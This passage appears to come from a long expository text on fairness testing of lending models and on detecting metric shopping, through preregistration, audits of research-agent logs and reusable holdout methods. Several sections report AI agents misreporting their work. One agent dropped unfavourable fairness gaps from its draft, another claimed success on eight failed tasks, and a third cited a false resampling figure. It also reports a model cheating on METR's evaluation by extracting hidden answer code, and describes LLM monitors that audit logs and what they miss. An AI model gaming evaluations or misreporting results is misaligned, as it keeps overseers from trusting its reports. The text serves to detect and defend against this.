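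Hofman and colleagues address part of this problem by splitting registration into two phases, one before any training and one before testing. Before the first phase, researchers may check the data for missing values but not examine how features relate to outcomes. Under that rule, the lender should not compare repayment across groups before it registers. In practice, it will often already know the base rates and can infer from them which criteria an accurate model is likely to fail. The developer should therefore state in the registration what it knew when filing.

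Several machine learning researchers who tried the two-phase template on a sample exercise might have produced biased performance estimates without it. That evidence comes from interviews, so it does not show how much registration reduces bias.

If the lender has already seen its old records, it can still commit to a criterion for outcomes that have not happened yet, such as those of the test loans, or for a model that has not been built yet.

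### Registering for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) develops that second option for research in which an LLM labels data. A researcher can reword the prompt until the labels support the conclusion they want. Ordinary preregistration does not prevent this, because anyone can try prompts on a released LLM before they register.

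Thomas and her co-authors propose a protocol in which the researcher uses current LLMs to settle the procedure, then registers it with a rule for which future LLMs are eligible. Only the result from the first eligible LLM released after registration counts.

They tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, LLMs judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. The reviews predate public LLMs, so the correct share was taken to be 0%. In the other, LLMs compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day should have fewer calories about half the time.

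The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 LLMs from four companies. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the LLM labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or judged the later day lower in at least 53% of the pairs. They then checked whether the same combination also succeeded on the next LLM. The mitigation rate is the share of hacks that did not carry over. The last row of the table, calculated from their published results, shows how often any combination crossed the threshold:

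| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Failed on the next LLM (mitigation rate) | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval for the mitigation rate | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| Carried over to the next LLM | 26% | 27% |
| All valid runs that crossed the threshold | 12% | 24% |

For the food diaries, a combination that had hacked one LLM was barely more likely than any other to hack the next one. Searching for a good prompt therefore gave the researcher almost no advantage once the protocol applied, which is what a commitment should achieve. But the threshold was low for such a small sample. An LLM guessing at random would judge the later day lower in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Many of the 44 hacks may therefore have been due to chance and would have disappeared in any fresh test.

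Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering it on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible LLM, Grok 4.20, appeared. Six of the seven combinations that had hacked the previous LLM failed on Grok 4.20. Seven cases are too few for a precise rate, but the test shows that the protocol is practical. The median wait for a new LLM was about ten days.

The mitigation rate stayed at 60% or more when a simulated researcher registered the combination that looked most promising. Real effects in the diary data were about as easy to detect as they were when the researchers retested the same LLM. Waiting without registering would have offered little protection, because four of the six LLMs released after the registration still had at least one combination that worked.

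Much of the template could apply to fairness tests. Thomas and colleagues want the eligibility rule to be precise enough that an outsider can tell whether a new model qualifies. They also require the plan to define invalid outputs and the conditions for abandoning a model. A lender could register equal opportunity as the fairness criterion for the next version of its model before training that version.

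The protocol applies even more directly when a research agent carries out the fairness test. A user could register the request and run it on the first eligible LLM released afterwards. This would prevent the user from repeatedly rewording the request until the agent picked a favourable criterion. Thomas and colleagues suggest building such commitments into automated research systems.

A lender can predict its next model better than a researcher can predict xAI's next release, because the lender builds the model itself. Model 1's equal precision is also more lasting than an LLM's response to one prompt, and a version retrained on similar applicants would probably have it too. A lender that had seen Model 1's scores could therefore register predictive parity for the next version and expect to pass. Registering a criterion for the next model protects against lucky results and prompts tuned to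 one LLM, but it does little to stop a lender from choosing a criterion that suits a whole line of similar models. The lender still needs a reason for the criterion that does not depend on the scores.

### What happens when nobody checks

Clinical trials show that registration achieves little if nobody compares it with the final report. The United States and many other jurisdictions require researchers to register a trial's outcomes in advance. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked for outcome switching in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from the planned ones without saying so. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines that require authors to declare such changes.

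| What the team checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials with at least one undeclared discrepancy | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Planned secondary outcomes reported correctly | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes added without a declaration | 365 (5.4 per trial) |
| New outcomes that authors declared as new | 13.7% |
| Correction letters that the journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |

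A trial counted towards the 87% if even one secondary outcome was missing, so the figure does not mean that most of the trials were misleading. Goldacre and colleagues recorded the discrepancies without judging motives. An earlier review that they cite gives some idea of the bias. In the studies that examined the question, switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials.

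The journals' replies help explain why the problem persisted. Two said they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, although the trials added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said any interested reader could compare the documents, a task that took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* considered errors in the registry the responsibility of the people who run it.

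A fairness registration should therefore name someone to compare it with the report before publication. It should also have only one official copy. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes across two registries and a protocol. The lender's nine entries would take much less time to check than a trial with a dozen secondary outcomes, but only the developer's records can show whether the developer ran other analyses first.

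Goldacre and colleagues counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the authors declared the change, because researchers often have good reasons to change a plan. They followed the same rule when they added two outcomes at the end of their own study, stating that these were not in the original protocol. The lender's amendment entry must both declare the change and include the result of the original plan.

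### One criterion or a fixed panel

The lender could instead register a panel of criteria and promise to report them all. For the three models, the gaps in percentage points would be:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| True positive rate | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| False positive rate | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Precision | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Criteria passed at 5 points | Equal opportunity, predictive parity | Equal opportunity, equalised odds | Demographic parity, predictive parity |

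This panel would show Model 1's gap in selection rates, which registering equal opportunity alone left out. But each model passes two of the four criteria for decisions, so the panel does not determine which model the lender may use. After the test, the lender could still argue that the two criteria its preferred model passed were the important ones.

Meding and Hagendorff's doubts about reporting every metric also apply to a panel of metrics, because its results can contradict each other. They also see less value in exploratory searches across metrics than across attributes such as age. But they think a full panel could expose hidden moral assumptions and give priority to the people affected by the decisions, who may care about a metric the developer would have left out.

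Their objection is strongest against a list of every metric the software can calculate. It is weaker against a short panel if the developer explains beforehand why each criterion is included and which one decides the result. Clinical trials already work this way, with primary and secondary outcomes. The lender could register equal opportunity as the deciding criterion and report the other gaps alongside it. Applicants in A and B could then use the relevant figures to object to the choice of criterion.

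The panel could also include different ways of applying one criterion, such as the groupings and test subsets that Simson and colleagues varied. Thomas and colleagues object that such robustness checks do not prevent p-hacking, because the researcher chooses which ones to run and report. Registering the list of checks before the results are known removes that freedom.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a result under several rules in June 2026. It was measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a task takes skilled people if the model completes it half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

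| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR identified its standard rule and said that none of the three values was a robust measurement. The last value is more than 20 times the first, so readers who saw only one of them would get very different impressions of the model's capability. With all three, readers can see that the scoring rule accounts for most of the difference. A fairness report could likewise identify its standard rule for handling disputed outcome labels and give the results under the alternatives.

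A panel protects readers only if the evaluator is free to publish all of it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, and METR acknowledges that the company could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### When the registered criterion becomes a target

A developer who knows which criterion will decide the result can build a model to satisfy it. Registration is partly meant to encourage this, but a model can meet a criterion in ways that harm the people the criterion is meant to protect. In *When Fairness Optimization Goes Wrong*, Favier and Calders describe an employer who meets demographic parity by hiring the five best men and five random women from a balanced pool, passing over the best-qualified women.

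In *Cherry on the Cake*, Favier and Calders (2024) say a model cherry-picks if it selects one person over someone in the same group who is more likely to have the outcome. Their definition has nothing to do with choosing a metric.

Suppose the lender registers predictive parity and its precision is 80% in group A. In group B, it approves 80 applicants, of whom 72 would repay, so precision is 90%. It could close the gap by lowering B's threshold and approving another 80 people with a 70% chance of repaying. On average, 128 of the 160 approved applicants would then repay, which is 80%. Or it could approve ten people who are certain to default, so that 72 of 90 would repay, which is also 80%. The lender might prefer the second method because it requires fewer loans, although none of the extra loans would go to people who would repay.

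Favier and Calders prove that cherry-picking can occur without the developer intending it. If software searches for the model with the best combination of performance and predictive parity, in some cases every optimal model involves cherry-picking. For demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates, there is always at least one optimal model without it, whatever measure of performance the developer uses. The developer can find such a model by setting a suitable threshold for each group, provided the underlying probabilities are accurate. This supports the lender's choice of equal opportunity, but it does not guarantee that the lender will pick a model without cherry-picking.

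The proof for predictive parity shows only that such cases exist, using a performance measure and a division into groups constructed for the purpose. Favier and Calders expect cherry-picking to happen fairly often in practice, because models frequently predict less well for minorities. They leave measuring its frequency to future research, since that would require almost perfect knowledge of people's true probabilities.

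Favier and Calders recommend training a well-calibrated model first and adjusting the thresholds afterwards, instead of training the model to satisfy the fairness criterion. A registration can require this with a rule that the lender must approve applicants in order of score within each group. It should also require a calibration check, because Favier and Calders warn that a model trained for fairness could hide cherry-picking by giving deserving people low scores.

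A registered panel provides another check on distorted rankings, since calibration alone will not catch all of them. In the example, B has 200 applicants who would repay. Lowering the threshold raises B's true positive rate from 36% to 64% on average, while approving the ten certain defaulters leaves it at 36%.

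## Detecting metric shopping in the logs of a research agent

A registration specifies what the final report should contain, but an evaluator needs a record of the work to see whether the developer tried other criteria first. Human developers rarely keep such a record. A research agent works through software, so another program can record each step as it happens. This execution log lists, in order, what the agent ran, what it saw and what it changed.

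### What the log has to record

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, list what logs can include: prompts, the model's responses and reasoning, its use of tools such as a code interpreter, the tools' output, and timestamps. An evaluator looking for metric shopping needs more detail than that. An entry showing that the agent ran a file called "evaluate" does not reveal which groups the file compared. For a fairness test, the log should hold the following:

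| Event | What the log should record |
|---|---|
| The agent calculates a metric | Time, formula, model version, dataset, groups, threshold and result, even if the agent later discards the result |
| The agent changes a definition | The old and new criterion, groups, outcome label, threshold or tolerance, and the time |
| The LLM takes a step | Everything it received beforehand, including earlier results |
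| The agent writes or edits the report | The full text of each draft |
| The user starts a run | A run number, even if the user abandons the run |

The third row matters because an agent's code can save a result to a file that the LLM never opens, and a result the LLM never received cannot have influenced its choice of metric. The last row covers the user, who can shop for a metric without leaving any sign of it in the log by running the agent five times and handing over the log from only one run.

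### Why the agent should not keep its own log

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a research agent that keeps its own records, which it can add to but is not supposed to change. It files each plan before the experiments that use it and stores a cryptographic fingerprint of every file, which would expose a later edit. But a fingerprint cannot expose a calculation that the agent never recorded. Agents' claims about their own work can also be wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an agent that reported success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification.

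Separate software can write the log instead. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents an auditing framework called TRACE, which attaches a logging program that the agent cannot see. The program records every tool call, every change to a file in the agent's workspace and the full text sent to the model. It also stores the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reports, because a provider can change the model behind a name.

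A developer can switch off the logger even if it is hidden from the agent. If the developer has an interest in the result, the evaluator or an independent host should run the agent and keep the log.

### Signs of metric shopping

Each of the following signs establishes something, but each also has an innocent explanation that the evaluator has to rule out:

| Sign in the log | What it establishes | Possible innocent explanation |
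|---|---|---|
| The agent calculated more criteria than it reported | Readers have seen only some of the results | The agent reported the criterion it had planned to use, and the others were checks on its code |
| The agent changed the criterion after seeing its value | The value could have influenced the change | The agent found an error in the data |
| The agent merged groups after a failure | The reported gap is not the one it first measured | One group was too small for a reliable estimate |
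| The planned decision rule is missing from the report | Readers cannot check the verdict against the plan | An edit for length removed it |

The first sign, unplanned analyses, is weak evidence on its own because agents routinely do more than they plan. An evaluator who treated every unplanned analysis as misconduct would accuse nearly everyone. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code a neutral prompt, it ran 2.6 times as many analyses as its plans implied, and every run exceeded its plan. Human teams ran 1.8 times as many as they had planned.

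*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) gives reviewers more useful questions. Did the agent make the change after an unfavourable result? Did the change make the outcome more favourable rather than fix a demonstrated error? Does the report omit completed results from the replaced version? The paper defines selective reporting as leaving completed unfavourable results out of the report or its conclusion. This definition requires no evidence of motive, so an evaluator can apply it by comparing the logs with the report.

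All these signs depend on the order of events, so they won't reveal an agent that uses base rates to predict which criterion a model will fail and then plans to test a different one. Siow and colleagues treat this as a separate violation, in which the agent designs a test that favours its conclusion from the start. Because the log would show nothing wrong, the evaluator has to judge whether the planned criterion suits the lending decision.

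### A short log for Model 1

Suppose that a lender asks an agent to assess Model 1 and that group B again consists of B1 and B2. The agent knows the size of each group from the start. The relevant entries, all invented, are:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | Plan: test equalised odds across A, B1 and B2. The model is fair only if every gap is within 5 points |
| 10:14 | True positive rates: A 80%, B1 90%, B2 50%. Largest gap: 40 points |
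| 10:16 | Agent merges B1 and B2. Reason: "B2 has only 50 applicants who would repay" |
| 10:17 | True positive rates: A 80%, B 80%. Gap: 0 points |
| 10:18 | False positive rates: A 20%, B 5%. Gap: 15 points |
| 10:21 | Selection rates: A 50%, B 20%. Gap: 30 points |
| 10:22 | Precision: A 80%, B 80%. Gap: 0 points |
| 10:30 | Draft 1 gives all five gaps, explains the merger and concludes that the model fails equalised odds |
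| 10:41 | Draft 2 concludes that the model "satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity". It omits the other three gaps, the merger and the decision rule |

The merger at 10:16 is the first entry that should worry an evaluator. It reduced the gap from 40 points to zero, and the reason for it was just as good at 10:02, when the agent planned to keep B2 separate. The reason also doesn't justify the merger. With 50 would-be repayers, B2's rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the data still show B2 doing much worse than A.

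Even so, the agent was only exploring up to 10:30. It tried four criteria and two groupings, and disclosed them all in Draft 1. Selective reporting began at 10:41, when the agent deleted the three unfavourable gaps and kept the two favourable ones. Draft 1 shows that the agent hadn't lost track of the missing results, but not why it removed them. An automated reviewer, for example, might have asked for a shorter report with a clearer conclusion.

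An ordinary program could find part of this by listing the criteria in the log and checking which ones appear in the report. Deciding whether an omission misleads readers takes judgement and is harder, and in practice these nine entries would be scattered among hundreds of others.

### How well does an automated detector work?

Luo and colleagues used an LLM, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect metric misuse and the three other faults they had studied. They gave it the task description and the finished paper, with or without the logs and code. For metric misuse, they told the LLM to consider whether the metrics suited the research goal, whether the agent had calculated several and reported only the favourable ones, whether the agent had used metrics consistently, and whether the paper justified the choice of metrics. The LLM then had to answer yes or no and cite evidence.

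They tested it on 200 projects for each fault, half of which had the fault:

| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate choice of datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting runs by test results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

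Overall accuracy was 51% from the paper alone, about chance, and 74% with the logs and code. For metric misuse, the detector that saw only the paper flagged sound projects slightly more often than faulty ones. This would be expected if every number in a selective report can be correct. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for any paper that an agent writes.

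The researchers found no deliberate metric misuse in the agents' own work, so they planted it by hand in existing projects. Planted misuse may be easier to spot than real misuse, because a hand edit can leave the log inconsistent with the rest of the project. Each rate is also based on only 100 cases, so it could be off by eight or nine percentage points.

Even if the rates hold, most flags will be wrong when metric shopping is uncommon. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 projects involve metric shopping. The detector catches 76 of them and also flags 29% of the other 900, which is 261 projects. The share of flags that are correct is

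$$\frac{76}{76+261} \approx 23\%$$

If half of all projects involved metric shopping, as in the test, the figure would be 72%. Nobody knows the real share, and intuition is a poor guide to it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 7 of 11 people expected the agent to p-hack or cherry-pick, but the researchers found no hidden or misrepresented experiments.

A detector with these error rates can still help evaluators decide which projects to read. An evaluator who read the 337 flagged projects would find 76 of the 100 cases, compared with about 34 in a random selection of the same size. But a flag alone doesn't justify rejecting a paper or accusing a developer.

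### Newer automated reviewers

Later systems have much better reported results, partly because they use stronger models and partly because they were tested differently. Siow and colleagues use two LLMs from different companies. One reads the log segment by segment and proposes violations, and the other checks each proposal and searches for anything missed. They tested the system on 60 logs, averaging about 800 steps each, that 17 human experts had annotated. 87% of the system's findings matched a violation the experts had recorded, and the system found 83% of all the recorded violations. With a weaker model as the checker, it found 54% of them.

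These two figures cover 14 types of violation together, and they fell to 73% and 72% when the system also had to name the right type. The figures are also not comparable with Luo and colleagues' false alarm rate, which counts sound projects wrongly flagged. When Siow and colleagues ran their system on 300 further logs, it found at least one violation in 299. An evaluator would therefore learn almost nothing from a yes/no flag for "some violation", and a fairness evaluator would have to check specifically for omitted criteria and changed groups.

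The most common violation in those 300 logs was a report that contradicted the agent's own records, with 1,541 of 3,964 findings. In one case, an agent resampled its data to test how consistently it would select the same image classifiers. It then changed the selection without repeating the test. The agent claimed in its final report that the core classifiers it chose had appeared in more than 90% of the resamples, but only one had, and the test had never included the newest one. A lender's agent could make the same mistake by retraining a model after its fairness test and reporting the old gap.

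How the log is organised also affects what a reviewer finds. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from an agent's report, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked an LLM to find the altered ones. The agent's log linked each analysis to its code, results and a written summary. The LLM achieved an F1 score of 0.965 (1 is perfect) with that log and 0.268 with only the report.

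That near-perfect score probably would not carry over to metric shopping. A reviewer can catch an altered number by checking it against the log, but metric shopping misleads by omission, and every number in the report still matches the log. One of the auditors' failures is closer to metric shopping. In a log from a simpler coding agent, all three automated audits missed that a report had dropped a warning about using the same validation data to choose and evaluate a model. The evidence was in the log, but spread across separate experiments.

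*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted partly with the UK AI Security Institute, found wider variation. The researchers built LLM scanners for four flaws in tests of AI agents, such as giving the agent access to the answer. Depending on the flaw and the LLM, a scanner caught 17% to 93% of the cases human graders confirmed, with false alarm rates of 3% to 16%. The graders could see the scanners' output, which may have made them agree with the scanners more often.

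Combining scanners means choosing between missed cases and false alarms. When two LLMs scanned logs for access to the answer, counting a flag from either one caught 75% of cases but also flagged 20% of logs without the flaw. A stricter rule that largely required both to agree caught 39% of cases and flagged 4% of logs without the flaw. If 10% of logs had the flaw, 29% of flags would be correct under the first rule and 52% under the second.

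Running one reviewer twice is not a useful check. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports an LLM judge that agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. The benchmark's scoring may contain errors too, but the judge's consistency doesn't show which was right.

### The cost of human review

Because so many flags are wrong, someone has to read the logs behind them. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) reports that independent reviewers spent hours reading the code and logs of an earlier AI Scientist system to work out what it had optimised, which took nearly as much effort as doing the research. At three hours each, reviewing the 337 flagged projects would take about 1,000 hours.

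An AI assistant may reduce the time needed to check a log. Queen and colleagues gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in a paper. The four who could question an LLM with access to the full log found 3.5 errors on average, while the four with only the paper and code found 0.25. The difference is large, but four people per group is too few to estimate how much time an assistant would save.

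Evaluators can also read a sample of the logs. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at cases that barely passed or failed, which in a fairness review would mean projects whose reported gap is just inside the tolerance. A random sample is better for learning whether an agent shops often. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a reviewer who catches 80% of cases and finds none in about 75 logs can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5%. This is weak evidence about any single report, and it doesn't apply if users can choose which logs to submit.

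### Work outside the log and unreliable explanations

A reviewer cannot find a calculation that the log does not contain. For example, a developer who already knows that Model 1 meets predictive parity can tell the agent to test for it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may miss misuse that never appears in the logs. An evaluator can make unlogged calculations less likely by running the agent without internet access and routing every metric calculation through a logged service, but neither measure covers what the developer did before the run.

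The log also contains the agent's explanations, which are weaker evidence than its actions. In the study by Gunsilius and colleagues, an evaluator who searched Luna's notes for an admission of shopping would have found only its claim of a "breadth check". An admission deserves more weight than other explanations, since an agent has little reason to invent one. Siow and colleagues therefore ask reviewers to check whether the final report includes the doubts an agent expressed while working. If the agent assessing Model 1 had written at 10:16 that merging the groups would hide the problem in B2, leaving B2 out of Draft 2 would be much harder to excuse.

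## Auditing on data the developer has not seen

A log covers only what happened during the run, so an evaluator also needs evidence that doesn't depend on how the developer worked. Held-out data, which neither the developer nor its agent sees before the final evaluation, can provide it. An auditor runs the finished model on this data and recalculates its fairness. This exposes a result that came from luck in the developer's own sample, but it exposes metric shopping only if the auditor calculates the criteria that the developer left out.

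The lender might publish a report giving the smallest measured gap in selection rates from the earlier d-hacking example, in which ten models each had a true gap of 10 points. Or it might report only that Model 1 has equal precision.

| Gap | Lender's data | New data, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, best-looking of ten models | 4 points | 10 points |
| Precision, Model 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
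| False positive rates, Model 1 (not reported) | 15 points | 15 points, if the auditor calculates it |

Testing on new data refutes the first report but confirms the second, because equal precision is a real property of Model 1. An auditor who checked only the reported figure could make the problem worse, since readers would see that an independent body had verified the claim. The auditor should therefore calculate the criterion that the lender registered or, if it registered none, a full panel of criteria.

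### How repeated tests wear out held-out data

Held-out data are most useful the first time they are used. If the lender sees the result, adjusts its model and tests again on the same records, the new model is partly fitted to their peculiarities, and after enough rounds the held-out data serve as a second training set.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing held-out data can inflate a model's measured accuracy. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label, so no model could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. They put half the records in a training set and half in a held-out set. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both halves, then built a model from the 500 with the strongest correlations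 in the training data. The model appeared to be over 63% accurate on both halves.

The analyst had used the held-out data only to check single attributes. Cross-validation, which rotates the records used for training and testing, would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to judge the model. Few people would check 10,000 attributes by hand, but a research agent could do it in minutes.

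### The reusable holdout

To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls access to the held-out data. The developer can use the training data freely and ask for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct decisions. Thresholdout also works for other quantities that no single record can change much, which should include a fairness gap if both groups are large.

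The auditor first sets a threshold, a noise level and a budget. For each question, Thresholdout then takes these steps:

1. If the budget has run out, it gives no answer.
2. Otherwise, it calculates the value on the training data and on the held-out data, and compares the difference with the threshold, to which it has added random noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training value, which the developer could have calculated anyway.
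4. If the difference is above the noisy threshold, it returns the held-out value plus noise and reduces the budget by one.

Suppose the lender asks about the gap in true positive rates for five versions of a model. The threshold is 4 points and the budget is 2. All the other figures are in percentage points:

| Version | Training gap | Held-out gap | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
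| First | 9.0 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 2 |
| Second | 6.0 | 8.5 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 2 |
| Third | 1.0 | 9.0 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Fifth | 2.0 | 6.0 | – | None | 0 |

The answer for the third version shows the lender that its 1-point gap does not hold outside the training data. The noise hides the influence of any single record (differential privacy), so the lender learns too little to fit its next model to the held-out sample.

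In the second version, the lender receives an answer of 6.0 when the held-out gap is 8.5, because an answer can be wrong by about as much as the threshold. That is too imprecise to judge whether a model meets a 5-point tolerance. An auditor could use Thresholdout to give feedback during development and keep a separate, untouched sample for the final assessment.

Thresholdout can answer a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. The number that reveal overfitting can grow only with the square of the number of held-out records. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) cites this limit in proposing an alternative. An auditor can answer more of the lender's questions before reaching the limit by using a one-sided version of Thresholdout, which counts a question against the limit only when the held-out gap is larger than the training gap.

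The formal guarantee requires more data than most fairness audits have. Suppose an auditor allows 100 questions and a budget of ten, and wants a 95% chance that every answer is within 5 points of the truth. The theorem then requires about 55 million held-out records. Dwork and colleagues ran their experiment with settings that the proof does not cover, and Thresholdout still prevented overfitting with 10,000 held-out records. When they made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst could still build a good model.

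None of this stops metric shopping. Model 1's precision gap is zero on both the training and the held-out data, so the lender could normally ask about it without penalty.

### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler method for machine learning competitions, where teams submit predictions repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. The method reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by at least a fixed step, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise, it repeats the old score.

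For a fairness gap, a lower score is better. With a step of 2 points, six submissions might give:

| Submission | Held-out gap | Needed for a new score | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 | – | 12 |
| 2 | 10.9 | Below 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 9.7 | Below 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 8.3 | Below 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.6 | Below 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 14.1 | Below 6 | 8 |

Submissions 2 and 4 were slightly better than the reported best, but such small improvements are often due to chance. By hiding them, the Ladder keeps the lender from building on a series of lucky results. The Ladder cannot certify a particular model, because it tracks only the best result so far. It reports 8 points for the sixth submission, a model with a gap of 14.1.

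Blum and Hardt proved that with $k$ submissions and $n$ held-out records, the Ladder's error grows no faster than $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$. If a team makes 10,000 submissions instead of 100, this limit rises by about 26%. On an ordinary leaderboard, which returns every score, the error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so the same increase can make it ten times larger. The proof covers average errors over one sample. A similar argument should work for a gap between two groups, but the size of the smaller group would limit the accuracy.

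A suitable step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets the step from the data. It requires an improvement of about one standard error over the best previous submission. They tested this version on 1,785 submissions to a contest run by the company Kaggle. The rankings barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder does not much distort a ranking that was already accurate, but it is weaker evidence of how well the method prevents overfitting.

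The protection weakens if one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An auditor should therefore count submissions per developer and treat a lender that runs 20 copies of a research agent as one participant.

### A service that keeps the data and counts submissions

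Someone other than the developer has to hold the data. An independent evaluation service could accept the lender's model as software, run it on private records, return only the agreed result, and publish how many models the lender has submitted.

The service's data remain useful for longer if it returns less information. Suppose the lender may submit ten models, and the service returns only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. Each new model can then depend only on all the earlier ones having failed, so a fixed strategy can produce at most ten different models. If the service instead reported the gap as one of 20 values and continued after a pass, the tenth model could depend on which of 20⁹ (512 billion) possible sequences of results came before it. Dwork and colleagues use the same kind of counting argument to limit overfitting.

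With only ten possible models, the service can use the Bonferroni correction, which cuts each unacceptable model's chance of passing by luck from at most 5% to at most 0.5%. But the correction also makes good models less likely to pass. With the lender's registered sample of 4,000 applicants per group, a model with a true positive rate of 80% in each group has a 32% chance of passing, down from 82%. The service would need about 6,700 applicants per group to raise that chance to 80%.

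### NIST's tests of face recognition

The closest working example is in face recognition, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that decide whether two photos show the same person. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* publishes two error rates by group, in tables last updated in March 2025. The false match rate is the share of photo pairs showing different people that the algorithm treats as the same person, which is a false positive rate. The false non-match rate is the share of photo pairs showing the same person that it fails to match, which equals one minus the true positive rate.

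The two measures correspond to the two halves of equalised odds, but NIST calculates them with different thresholds and photos, so they do not describe a single set of decisions. For false matches, NIST compares 50 groups formed from five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. It fixes each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, so developers cannot choose a threshold that makes the gaps look smaller.

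NIST also summarises the same rates in several ways. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs in each of three groups and 9 in 100,000 in a fourth. The worst rate is 9 times the best, 5.2 times the geometric mean and 3 times the arithmetic mean. A developer who could choose would probably report the lowest ratio, but NIST's table includes all three.

NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated 2025) limits developers to one submission every four months in the main tracks. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) for the track on finding one face among many, developers cannot enter anonymously, and NIST will publish all results under the developer's name. Developers send compiled software and can withdraw without a public record only before NIST receives it. A developer therefore cannot submit several algorithms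 and keep the bad results private.

Developers can still advertise their best figure, but the agreement requires them to include the address of NIST's website, where readers can find the others. NIST does not say which error rate should decide whether an algorithm is acceptable, because that depends on how the algorithm is used. The agreement also allows developers to submit software that they do not sell, so a good result may not apply to the product that customers use. A service for lenders could address this by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model and comparing it with the fingerprint of the model in use.

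In July 2026, NIST launched a broader service, the AI Technology Evaluation, which also keeps its test data private. NIST (2026) plans to publish scores with measures of uncertainty, but at launch the service had three tests and results from one model. None of the tests measures group fairness. Unlike the face recognition tests, each has a single stated metric, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*.

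### When the auditor lacks the right data

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that outside evaluators often have limited access to companies' data and to the inner workings of their models. In a fairness audit, the missing data may be group membership. If the lender does not record it, the auditor may have to guess it from names and addresses, and random mistakes make gaps between groups look smaller. If the auditor guesses correctly for 80% of the people in each group, Model 1's 15-point gap in false positive rates shrinks to about 9 points, which would pass a 10-point tolerance. Asking a sample of applicants for their group would avoid this error, although those who answer may differ from those who refuse.

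Small groups are another obstacle, because a private test set contains no more information about B2 than a public one of the same size. The service can collect extra records from small groups or combine several years of data. Small groups are less of a problem for NIST, because its demographic tests have used more than 18 million images of over 8 million people and it can compare each photo with many others. A thousand portraits make 499,500 pairs, though these are not independent, while a thousand loan applicants provide only a thousand outcomes.

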